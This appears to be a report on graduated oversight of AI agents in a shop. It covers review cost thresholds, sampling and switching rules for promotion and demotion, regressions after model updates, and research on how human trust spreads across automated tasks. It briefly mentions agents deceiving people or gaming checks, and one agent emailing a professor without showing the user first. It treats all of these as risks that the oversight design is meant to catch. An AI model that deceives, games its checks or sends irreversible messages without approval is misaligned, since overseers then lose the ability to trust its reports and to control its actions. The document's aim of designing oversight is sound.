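| Code fixes | 9.7% | £200 | £17 | £20 | Sampled audits |
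| Refunds | 15.4% | £80 | £11 | £1 | Review everything |
| Contract summaries | 8.6% | £1,000 | £77 | £30 | Review everything |

Code fixes fail far more often than emails, yet neither is worth reviewing in full, because a developer's time is expensive.

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming gave factories nearly the same rule. As SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains, a factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing the damage later, and inspect none otherwise. One television maker tested every circuit at $0.30 each, although only 0.015% were bad and a repair cost $30, which wasted $17.76 per television. For a department store, checking every transaction was cheapest, because a check cost $0.25, a later correction cost $500 and one transaction in 1,000 was wrong.

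Deming's version assumes that inspection catches every error. If a reviewer stops paying attention, the agent will look more reliable than it is, so the shop has to measure its reviewers' catch rate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slipping known errors into their work. If reviewers find 27 of 30 planted errors, the exact 95% interval for the catch rate is 73% to 98%.

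Permissions can reduce the loss from each failure instead of the failure rate. At a 15.4% failure rate, a £1 review of a refund isn't worthwhile if the average loss per failure is below about £7. The shop could therefore let the agent pay tiny refunds without review, provided the payment system enforces a limit on their size.

Sometimes an agent shouldn't handle a class of task even with full review. Suppose a member of staff can handle a refund from scratch for £3 and fails 1% of the time, which brings the average cost to £3.80. A reviewed refund from the agent costs £2.65 on average, made up of £1 for the review, £1.23 for errors that slip through and £0.42 for redoing the ones reviewers catch. But partial refunds failed 33% of the time in the fresh audit, and at that rate the average rises to about £4.57. That is more than it costs to have staff do them, so the shop should take partial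 refunds away from the agent.

### Where the simple rule needs adjusting

The rule recommends all or nothing because it treats each error as separate. If the agent records a wrong promise in its memory of past customers, however, it may repeat the promise in later emails. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this effect. If a is the share of actions that nobody reviews and h is the expected harm from one of them, the cost per action is

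c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + β × a),

where β measures how strongly unreviewed errors spread. When h is less than c, the cheapest share to leave unreviewed is (c − h) ÷ (2 × β × h), up to a maximum of 100%. Email has an h of about £0.65 and a c of £1. With a β of 1.5, the shop should leave only 18% of emails unreviewed, whereas with a β of zero it could leave them all. Few operators will know their β, but they can check whether the agent reuses its own earlier work.

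A review can also delay other work more on some days than on others. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) derive a similar threshold for checking an AI draft, but they count the delay that each review causes to other waiting tasks. In one of their worked examples, risky drafts become more common, the queue grows, and the error risk at which a review is worthwhile rises from 11% to 33%. Busy reviewers therefore have a reason to leave more drafts unchecked just as the drafts get worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises setting a maximum load per reviewer in advance. If the queue exceeds it, the operator slows the work, pauses less important agents or adds reviewers.

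An operator can also review only the riskier tasks within a class, if it can tell which ones they are. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records, sending the cases where an agent was least confident to a human reviewer. Two systems were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target of 76% with human help, the first needed review of 39.2% of its cases and the second only 29.6%, since its confidence was a better guide to its errors. (The researchers assumed a success rate for the human reviewers instead of measuring it.)

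### Severe errors call for the upper end of the interval

The estimated failure rate is the right number to use when errors are cheap. Expected cost rises in proportion to the failure rate, so uncertainty about the rate makes no difference on average. If the true failure rate for emails were 6.4%, the top of its exact interval, leaving an email unreviewed would cost the shop only about 15p more than reviewing it.

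That reasoning is unsafe when an error is severe or irreversible, because the shop may not survive long enough for good and bad luck to average out, and it can't undo the harm after it gets better evidence.

For example, suppose the agent has deleted 100 closed customer accounts without a mistake. A wrong deletion costs £500 and can't be reversed. A manager's check costs £10 and catches 90% of wrong deletions, so it saves money if the agent's error rate is above 2.2%. The pooled estimate is 2/125, or 1.6%, and at that rate a check saves 1.6% × 90% × £500 = £7.20. But 100 successes rule out only rates above about 3%, and at 3% a check saves £13.50. The manager should keep checking until the record rules out rates above 2.2%, which takes 134 deletions in total without a mistake. The 34 extra checks cost £340, less than one wrong deletion.

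For any target success rate, Chatrath and colleagues choose a review policy using one set of cases, freeze it, and test it on cases they held back. The policy qualifies only if the lower end of the interval for its success rate is above the target. If they change the policy after seeing those results, they need new cases to test it.

### Tightening and relaxing checks by rule

If the shop decides case by case when to trust the agent more, one embarrassing email may weigh more than a hundred good ones. Factories avoid this with switching rules, which set in advance what evidence increases or reduces inspection. The best-known set is in ISO 2859-1, an international standard for accepting or rejecting batches of goods based on samples. The standard can also apply to data, records and administrative procedures (ISO, 1999).

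The rules in the current edition of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) are meant to protect the buyer when quality falls and to reward consistently good quality with cheaper inspection. The standard applies separately to each producer and each production process, much as an operator rates each task class separately. The new edition adds a stage in which inspectors skip some batches at random.

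Under SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, inspection becomes tighter when two out of five or fewer consecutive batches fail, and returns to normal after five batches in a row pass. It becomes lighter once a running score reaches 30, and a single failed batch ends the lighter inspection. If five batches fail under tightened inspection, inspection and acceptance of the goods both stop. An older American military standard uses ten accepted batches in a row instead of the score, according to SQC Online's *Switching Between Normal, Reduced, and Tightened Inspection*.

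Deming would have objected to this model, since Baudin (2017) reports that he denounced acceptance sampling as a waste of money that guaranteed some customers would get defective goods. But he objected to using a sample to decide which batches to ship. The shop samples emails that have already gone out, to check whether the failure rate is still low enough to justify sending them unreviewed. Deming's own rule requires this information, since even "no inspection" means enough checking to know that the process is stable.

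The following schedule adapts the rules to email, assuming 400 emails a week. A batch is 20 checked emails, and it fails if three or more are wrong.

| Level | Agent's permission | Checks | To gain freedom | To lose freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft (entry level) | Writes emails for a person to send | Every email | Five batches pass in a row, with at most 4 failures in the 100 emails, and a manager approves | Five batches fail: the agent stops writing emails |
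| 2. Sampled | Sends emails | 1 in 10, at random | Ten batches pass in a row, and a manager approves | Two of five consecutive batches fail: back to level 1 |
| 3. Reduced | Sends emails | 1 in 20, at random, and never fewer | None | One batch fails: back to level 2 |

One severe failure, such as sending a customer's data to a stranger, also returns the agent to level 1 immediately, as does any sign of deception.

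An agent with a true failure rate of 3% has about a 79% chance of passing the first test, while one with a rate of 10% has about a 2% chance. The shop should test separate groups of 100 emails, because even a bad agent would eventually have a lucky run in a continuous record.

At level 2, an agent whose failure rate stays at 3% will be demoted by bad luck about once in 630 batches, or once in six years. If its failure rate jumps to 10%, demotion takes seven batches on average, or three and a half weeks, and the agent sends about 140 bad emails in that time. Doubling the audits would halve the delay for an extra £40 a week. The audit share can't fall to zero, because without audits the shop would have to wait for customers to complain.

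A person must approve each promotion, but an agent can be demoted without approval, because a delay in promotion takes up only some staff time. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose the same rule for agents whose freedom grows separately for each skill. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) also requires human approval for promotion, along with a minimum number of tasks and a limit on how often people override or reject the agent's work. Neither proposal offers strong evidence that its promotion rules work. Weber and Taneja's trial tested how to recover quality after the work changed, not whether promoted agents stayed reliable, and it used 40 to 60 prompts per condition with a language model as judge.

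### What to do after each diagnosis

A failure that affects only one class of task leads to restrictions on that class alone. If the refund instructions are out of date, the agent keeps its current level for email, but refunds go back to full review, or to human staff, until someone corrects the file and the agent passes a fresh batch.

After a systemic failure, the shop uses its table of components to find every class that shares the cause, and restricts them all. If the document search returns old files, email goes back to level 1. Refunds and contract summaries already get full review, but that may not help if the reviewers use the same document search, because they would check the agent's work against the same old file and approve it. The shop then has to give the reviewers another source or stop the work.

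While the cause is unknown, the shop should set temporary limits in proportion to what is at stake. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that a fault has doubled every failure rate, each expected rate is 1.5 times as high, and so is the saving from each review. For code fixes, the saving rises from £17 to £26, above the £20 cost, so a developer should check every fix for now. For email, it rises to £0.97, just under the £1 cost, so more frequent audits are a reasonable compromise. Data entry, at £0.20, still needs no extra review. Irreversible actions, such as deleting accounts, should wait until the tests are finished. The limits need an end date tied to those tests, or they may stay in place after the suspicion is resolved.

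If the agent deceived someone or gamed a check, more review of the same kind may not help much. The shop should withdraw permissions that depend on the agent's own reports and have reviewers work from records it can't create or change, such as bank statements.

An agent's rating may change even when its work has not. Weber and Taneja would restore an earlier version and review more often if the agent has declined, collect new examples of good work if the experts have changed how they work, and revise the criteria and rescore old results if the grading has changed.

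### Classes with no record

When an agent starts on a new class of task, the shop should review all of its work in that class, however well it has done in others. Baudin describes the same practice in factories, which inspect every item from a new supplier until the supplier has earned trust. The agent's record in similar classes can help the shop decide whether to try it on the new one. For example, if the agent handles refunds badly, the shop may not want it to attempt invoice corrections.

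Some classes will never have enough tasks for a promotion schedule. At two contracts a week, five batches of 20 would take almost a year. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020) has a separate part for single batches and short series, where switching rules don't apply. It bases its plans on a limiting quality, a level so poor that a batch at that level should have little chance of acceptance. For contract summaries, the equivalent is how high the agent's failure rate could be, given its record. After one failure in ten summaries, that rate could be high enough to justify continuing to review every summary.

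### After a model update

An update can raise an agent's average while making it worse at some tasks, as the industry results for Claude showed earlier. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small open-weight models. All six updates raised average accuracy, by 4 to 29 percentage points. Yet in the five updates between comparable versions, each new model failed some problems that the old one had solved, 10 to 17 on one coding benchmark and 17 to 40 on another.

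Larger models show similar reversals. *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents hours to improve working software and scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Type of task | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.6 | MiMo v2 Pro | MiMo v2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System optimization | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Puzzles | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Model development | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Graphics-chip code | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
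| Overall | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

There were only four graphics-chip tasks and seven model-development tasks, so the small declines could be due to chance. Averages can also hide a change in how a model behaves. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) scored models on emotional support and found that GPT-5 had become much worse at holding back advice. Most model families improved steadily, and Claude Opus 4.7 improved on all nine measures.

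Changes to the harness carry the same risk. In *The Regression Tax* (2026), agents were given libraries of written skills. Across 18 combinations, they passed 553 tasks they had failed before and failed 324 they had passed. Every library broke at least two tasks. An operator who saw only the net gain of 229 tasks would miss the new failures, though some of them may be ordinary variation between runs.

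The old record still has some value after an update, but less than its size suggests. The shop can count each old result as a fraction of a new one:

weight = v ÷ (v + u),

where v is the error variance of the old record in log-odds and u is the variance of the changes that updates usually bring. For the 200 audited emails, v is 0.17. If an update typically doubles or halves a failure rate, u is about 0.49, and the weight is 0.26. The 200 emails then count as about 52, with 1.6 failures. A record of 2,000 emails with the same failure rate would count as only 68.

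Suppose 5 of the first 50 emails fail after the update. With the old record at full weight, the pooled estimate of the failure rate is 13/275, or 4.7%, which is below email's break-even rate of 5.6%. With the old record discounted, the estimate is 6.7%, so the shop should review every email again. Discarding the old record would give 9.3%, which relies too much on 50 emails. The shop can estimate its own value of u by recording how much each class's failure rate changes at each update.

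The shop should first retest the classes where the agent acts with the least supervision, such as data entry, because a decline there could go unnoticed for months. Refunds fail most often, but a person already checks each one, so a decline will show up within days. Among the unsupervised classes, the shop should start with those that have the most damaging errors and those that use a changed component. Before switching versions, it should run both on the same tasks with known answers, so that it can count the tasks that only the new version fails as well as the total number of failures.

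If the old version is still available, the shop can keep it for any class where the new one does worse. Choosing between versions task by task is harder. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of tasks back to the old model, and only one of the three examples they highlight gave a clear net gain.

### Precedents in medicine and aviation

Medicine and aviation already grant trust by task. In 2005 the medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed that supervisors judge trainees on "entrustable professional activities", such as admitting a patient or delivering a baby. A trainee typically progresses from watching to acting with a supervisor present, then with one on call, and finally alone. Hospitals also grant qualified surgeons privileges for particular procedures and review those privileges periodically. An airline captain needs a type rating for each type of large aircraft and must pass regular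 simulator checks.

These systems combine trust in a person's ability at one kind of task with trust in the person overall. A pilot who fails a check on one aircraft type may keep the rating for another, but a pilot who loses a medical certificate can't fly any type. In the United States, a pilot who falsifies a logbook can lose any certificate they hold.

Hospitals and airlines show that large institutions can manage trust by task for decades. They are weaker evidence that doing so prevents harm, because few comparable hospitals or airlines work without such rules. The comparison with AI agents also has limits. A surgeon with no record in a procedure still has years of general training, and supervisors expect a trainee to ask for help when a case is beyond their ability, which most agents do unreliably. Every copy of an agent can also make the same mistake at once, while a surgeon's error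 affects one patient at a time.

A supplier can replace an agent's model overnight and keep its name. Aviation has had a similar problem. Regulators let pilots of earlier Boeing 737s move to the 737 MAX after a short computer course, which didn't mention new software that could push the nose down. False sensor readings triggered that software before two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

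## How people spread trust across tasks, and how to show them the record

Staff may ignore an agent's ratings even when the operator keeps a separate one for each class of task. After the agent gets a refund wrong, a shop worker may start rereading its emails, even though its email record is good. Psychologists call this system-wide trust, in which a person judges several automated aids as one unit, so a fault in one lowers trust in the rest. Someone with component-specific trust judges each aid by its own results, which is close to what Lee and See call high functional specificity.

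### One bad gauge among several

Most experiments on system-wide trust simulate aviation tasks. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people fly a simulated drone while watching two gauges for faults. Each gauge had an automated aid, and one aid was more reliable than the other. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate for the whole system.

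With two gauges, the worse aid is half of the system, so a low opinion of the whole is understandable, but in later experiments it was a smaller part. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) reports that Rice and Geels found the same effect in 2010 with four gauges, three of which had perfect aids. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (2013) reports an experiment with eight gauges in which seven aids were always right and one was right 70% of the time. Distrust still spread to the seven perfect aids, and it spread more when the bad aid gave false alarms than when it missed real faults. If the same holds for agents, wrongly flagging an honest customer as a fraudster could hurt staff's trust in the agent's other work more than letting a fraudulent refund through.

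In their 2016 study, Rice and colleagues had 94 Americans imagine a flight online, either with the oxygen masks dropping by mistake or without that fault. Those who imagined the fault reported less trust in the masks and in the plane's other devices, including the autopilot and the landing gear. Another 120 people did the same exercise with a rental car, and a faulty low-fuel light lowered trust in devices such as the antilock brakes. The only predictor of who would lose trust in the other devices was how negatively people felt when automation failed, which accounted for 21% of the variance on the plane and 18% in the car. Age, income and experience with automation didn't predict it.

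These participants rated their trust but never had to act on it. Their wider distrust may also have been reasonable, since an airline whose oxygen masks malfunction might neglect its landing gear too, and the participants knew nothing else about the plane. The gauge experiments are better evidence of an error because the other aids in them worked perfectly throughout.

Some people do keep their trust separate. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes experiments from the 1990s in which Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automated subsystems. When one subsystem began to fail, people's trust in it could change without affecting their trust in the others. Those experiments ran over several days, while most later ones gave people little time with the system. Many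 later ones also imposed time pressure or a second task, which may have left people too busy to track each aid. Shop staff who work with an agent for months are more like the plant operators, so they may learn to trust it separately for each kind of task. However, Lopez and colleagues note that nobody has tested the effect of longer experience.

### What people expect of an AI's abilities

People might spread trust across an agent's tasks even more readily than across gauges, because gauges are separate devices, whereas one agent does all of the shop's work. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, studied this with 203 online workers. Each worker answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, which was either an AI or another person. Two-thirds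 of the workers then saw the real scores. The researchers matched the AI partners to the human partners on each topic, so both had similar strengths and weaknesses.

The workers noticed that an AI was better at some topics than others. A statistical model that gave the partner a separate perceived ability for each topic predicted their estimates better than a model with one general ability. But the workers expected an AI's abilities to be much more correlated than a person's. When a weak AI scored below their expectations in the first round, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, even though their first estimates for mathematics and video games had been too low on average. In the fourth round, their estimates were still too close to the AI's overall average.

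Some pull towards the average is sensible, since partial pooling does the same. Before the last round, the workers had seen the partner's scores on 36 questions per topic. With a prior worth 25 tasks, like the shop's, a good estimate would still give the prior 41% of the weight. The workers erred by pooling too much, and by doing so more for an AI than for a person with the same record.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) seems at first to report the opposite. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic. Most randomly paired questions led to no revision, so the researchers searched for pairs that did change people's minds.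 The 18,972 judgments they collected therefore include many more revisions than random pairs would have produced.

Both results can hold because the studies measured different things. Kelly and colleagues measured what people believed about whole topics after seeing sets of 12 answers, while Vafa and colleagues measured how far a single answer changed a belief about one other question. Suppose someone expects an AI to fail on 8% of questions in each of two topics, holds that belief as firmly as the shop's prior, and assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the topics. One wrong answer on the first topic should raise the expected failure rate on the second to only about 9.6%, a change so small that the person might report none. Six wrong answers in a set of 12 should raise it to about 13%. A person can therefore believe that an AI's abilities are correlated and still learn almost nothing about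 one topic from a single answer on another. The random pairs that Vafa and colleagues drew from 79 tasks were also less alike than the four trivia topics that Kelly and colleagues used.

Vafa and colleagues also report that people become overconfident in the largest models when errors are costly, but the evidence for this is indirect. They trained a small language model on the survey to predict people's beliefs, then compared the predicted beliefs with the real answers of eight larger models. Each answer earned a score:

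score for a right answer = b

score for a wrong answer = α × (1 − b),

where b is the predicted belief that the model would be right, and α is how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. The researchers divided the total by the highest possible total, so a perfect match would be 1. With α = 1, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. With α = 99, which suits a person who would use a model only when at least 99% sure of it, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, because people would have expected it to get right many questions that it got wrong.

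The much smaller Alpaca 7B had the best score at that setting, 0.392, so the difference was slight, and all eight models are now old. Still, a success can mislead people. In one case, participants saw Llama-2 70B correctly track players who swapped positions in a football team and became more confident that it would answer a nearly identical question, which it got wrong. Staff who see the agent handle a complicated refund well may likewise assume it can handle simple ones, so the shop should audit those too.

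### Easy errors and unwanted emails

People respond to how many errors they see, but perhaps less to which tasks the errors were on. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, all on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. The participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned them $0.50.

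Average bids fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If participants had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, those chances would have been worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Their bids therefore fell by less than a third as much as the tool's record would suggest. (They had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may also have doubted their own ability.)

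People bid an average of $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected a clear effect, partly because Raux and Dreyfuss had found that people judge an AI to be less accurate after an error on an easy task than after one on a hard task. Easy errors may change what people think more than what they do. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, easy errors did lower people's general expectations of how useful AI would be to them. In a comparison the researchers hadn't planned, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones.

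A failure on an easy task is a better warning of a systemic fault than a failure on a hard one, as an earlier section showed. Staff may not treat it as a warning, so the shop should set its log to flag failures on easy tasks automatically.

Anthis and colleagues used only one kind of task, so they couldn't measure whether distrust spread to others. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) examines that question, using scripted AI answers to control how accurate the system appears on each task. According to Pochampally and colleagues, who cite this research, people's expectations of a multi-purpose system depend on the order of their experiences, and people revise those expectations cautiously from one task to the next. First impressions may therefore last, which is a reason to show staff the agent's record before they start working with it.

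Pochampally and colleagues had 20 students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students rated each task from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve actions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
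| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had emailed a professor without showing them the message first. Submitting the wrong assignment could have done more harm, but students could check the agent's answer about the assignment before acting on it. The researchers therefore think students withdrew trust because the email was irreversible and visible to someone else. But the email also had the lowest success rating, so doubts about its quality may explain part of the drop. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't separate the possible causes.

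If the students did the tasks in the order listed, their low trust in the agent's email didn't spread, since they rated the next three tasks about the same as the first. That is encouraging, but the study was small and didn't plant any failures. The ratings also show that wanting to approve an action is different from doubting the agent's skill. One student thought the agent had done a good job with the email but still considered it risky to send without a check. The shop should ask its staff about each concern separately, because an approval button would address the first but not the second, which requires better emails.

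### When distrust should spread

In the gauge experiments, any spread of distrust counts as an error because the aids worked independently. An agent often uses the same components for different kinds of task, so distrust that spreads from one kind to another may be correct. Rice and colleagues conclude that what matters is whether operators can tell when systems depend on each other. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that is safe only if every subsystem works. Once one subsystem becomes unreliable, the operator should stop using all of them.

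After an agent gets a refund wrong, a shop worker may start to distrust its emails too. That distrust is justified if the order database returned incomplete records, because the agent also uses those records to answer customers, but not if the payment system caused the error, because email doesn't use it. The worker may feel equally uneasy in both cases, so they can't tell from the feeling whether the distrust is justified.

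A £1 review of an email normally saves only £0.65, so reviewing all of a week's 400 emails would waste about £140. But if the database fault has raised the failure rate to 10%, each review saves £1.80, and a manager who dismissed the worker's concern as irrational would lose about £320 a week.

### Attempts to keep trust separate

Giving people more information has not been enough to stop distrust from spreading. In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011), participants monitored four gauges with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved participants' overall performance, but they still largely treated the aids as a unit. Lopez and colleagues describe two similar results. Walliser and colleagues gave people feedback on each component, which helped them tell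 the components apart, but one bad component still lowered trust in the good ones. Distrust also spread between drones when Kluck and colleagues gave them different colours, sizes and wing shapes.

Lopez and colleagues tested voices instead. They had 82 students use a simulated smart home that adjusted the lights in four rooms. Half the students used one voice assistant for the whole house, and the other half used a different named assistant in each room. All the lights worked every time for the first 12 rounds. For the next 48, the living-room lights worked only 60% of the time. The students rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each stage.

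| Lights | One voice: before | One voice: after | Four voices: before | Four voices: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Average of other rooms | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |

With four voices, trust fell for the living room, and the small changes for the other rooms were not significant. With one voice, trust in the other rooms rose. Because the lights in those rooms hadn't changed, the researchers take the rise as a sign of system-wide trust. They conclude that separate voices helped people judge each component by itself.

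The researchers acknowledge that students with one voice may simply have calibrated their trust better. The other rooms' lights had never failed, so a rating of 65 was closer to the truth than 42. Students with one voice also rated the good rooms 44 points above the bad one, compared with 18 points for those with four voices. The number of voices had no significant effect on how often students used the automation.

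A shop could copy the idea by giving its agent one name for email and another for refunds. This would be risky because both names would refer to the same model, with many of the same tools. If separate names did stop distrust from spreading, they would also stop it when a shared database failed and staff should distrust both.

Another approach is to tell people when their trust seems too high or too low. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that estimates how much the user trusts it and how trustworthy it is, and displays a message when the two differ by more than a set amount. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, over 144 recorded steps. A hidden observer planted faults and entered the evidence about the chatbot's performance, so the trial tested the design and can't show how users in general behave.

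The first problem came from using a global rating. The chatbot took its starting trustworthiness, 0.925, from the underlying model's score on a general knowledge test. The participants' starting trust averaged 0.658, so the system classified all 15 as trusting it too little before they had asked it anything. It shows such users a standard message that it generally performs well and that they can rely on it. A lawyer could therefore be encouraged to rely on the chatbot before there was any evidence about its legal work. Ding and colleagues now recommend starting from evidence about the kind of task at hand, or showing no verdict until there is enough of that evidence.

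The messages also did little. When a message appeared alone, estimated trust stayed the same in 21 of the 26 steps where the system classed it as too high, and in 26 of the 38 where the system classed it as too low. Corrected answers seemed to work better. They closed some of the gap in all six cases of apparent overtrust, but mainly because the system counted each correction as evidence in its own favour. Ding and colleagues also found that a single number for the gap doesn't show what caused it, so neither the system nor the user can tell what to fix.

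### What to put in front of staff

A display for the shop should therefore start with the separate classes and explain any failure that affects more than one of them. Suppose the document search began returning old policy files on 4 June. The display could carry a short notice that names the fault, its date and the classes that use the search, with this table below it:

| Task class | Failures before 4 June | Likely range | Failures since | Uses document search? | Permission now |
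|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer email | 6 of 200 | 1–6% | 3 of 20 | Yes | A person sends every email |
| Data entry | 3 of 150 | 0–6% | 0 of 15 | No | Unchanged |
| Code fixes | 12 of 120 | 5–17% | 1 of 12 | No | Unchanged |
| Refunds | 8 of 40 | 9–36% | 3 of 10 | Yes | Full review against the current policy |
| Contract summaries | 1 of 10 | 0–45% | No audits yet | Yes | Full review against the original contract |

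The case counts and likely ranges show staff how little the shop knows about contract summaries. The split by date keeps 200 old emails from hiding three failures in 20 recent ones. The fifth column shows which other tasks staff should trust less, and the notice explains why. If nobody has found the cause yet, the notice should say so and give the date by which the shop expects test results. The overall failure rate of 5.8% is best left off the page, since people's estimates for each task already stay too close to the average without it.

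None of these experiments tested such a display with people who supervise AI agents, and the results with gauges suggest that it won't be enough by itself. The shop should rely on the rules from the previous section, rather than the display, to keep permissions right. Staff can still tighten checks if they record a reason and a date to review the decision.

Training may also help. Rice and colleagues suggest warning operators about system-wide trust and teaching them how their systems depend on each other, but they didn't test this and had no pilots in their samples. The shop's staff could practise on old failures with known causes. A worker would read what went wrong, choose which classes of task to check, and then see which ones the fault had affected. The exercises should include both local and systemic faults, or staff may learn to give the same answer every time.

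To check whether any of this works, the shop can ask staff, before they see each month's audits, how many failures they expect in the next 100 tasks of each class. A worker who answers between 5 and 7 for everything is still using a global rating. If a payment fault raises someone's estimate for email from 3 to 8 while the audits still find 3, distrust has spread without a good reason. The shop should also count how often staff reread emails they don't need to check, because people's ratings didn't always match their behaviour in the experiments with voices and diagrams.
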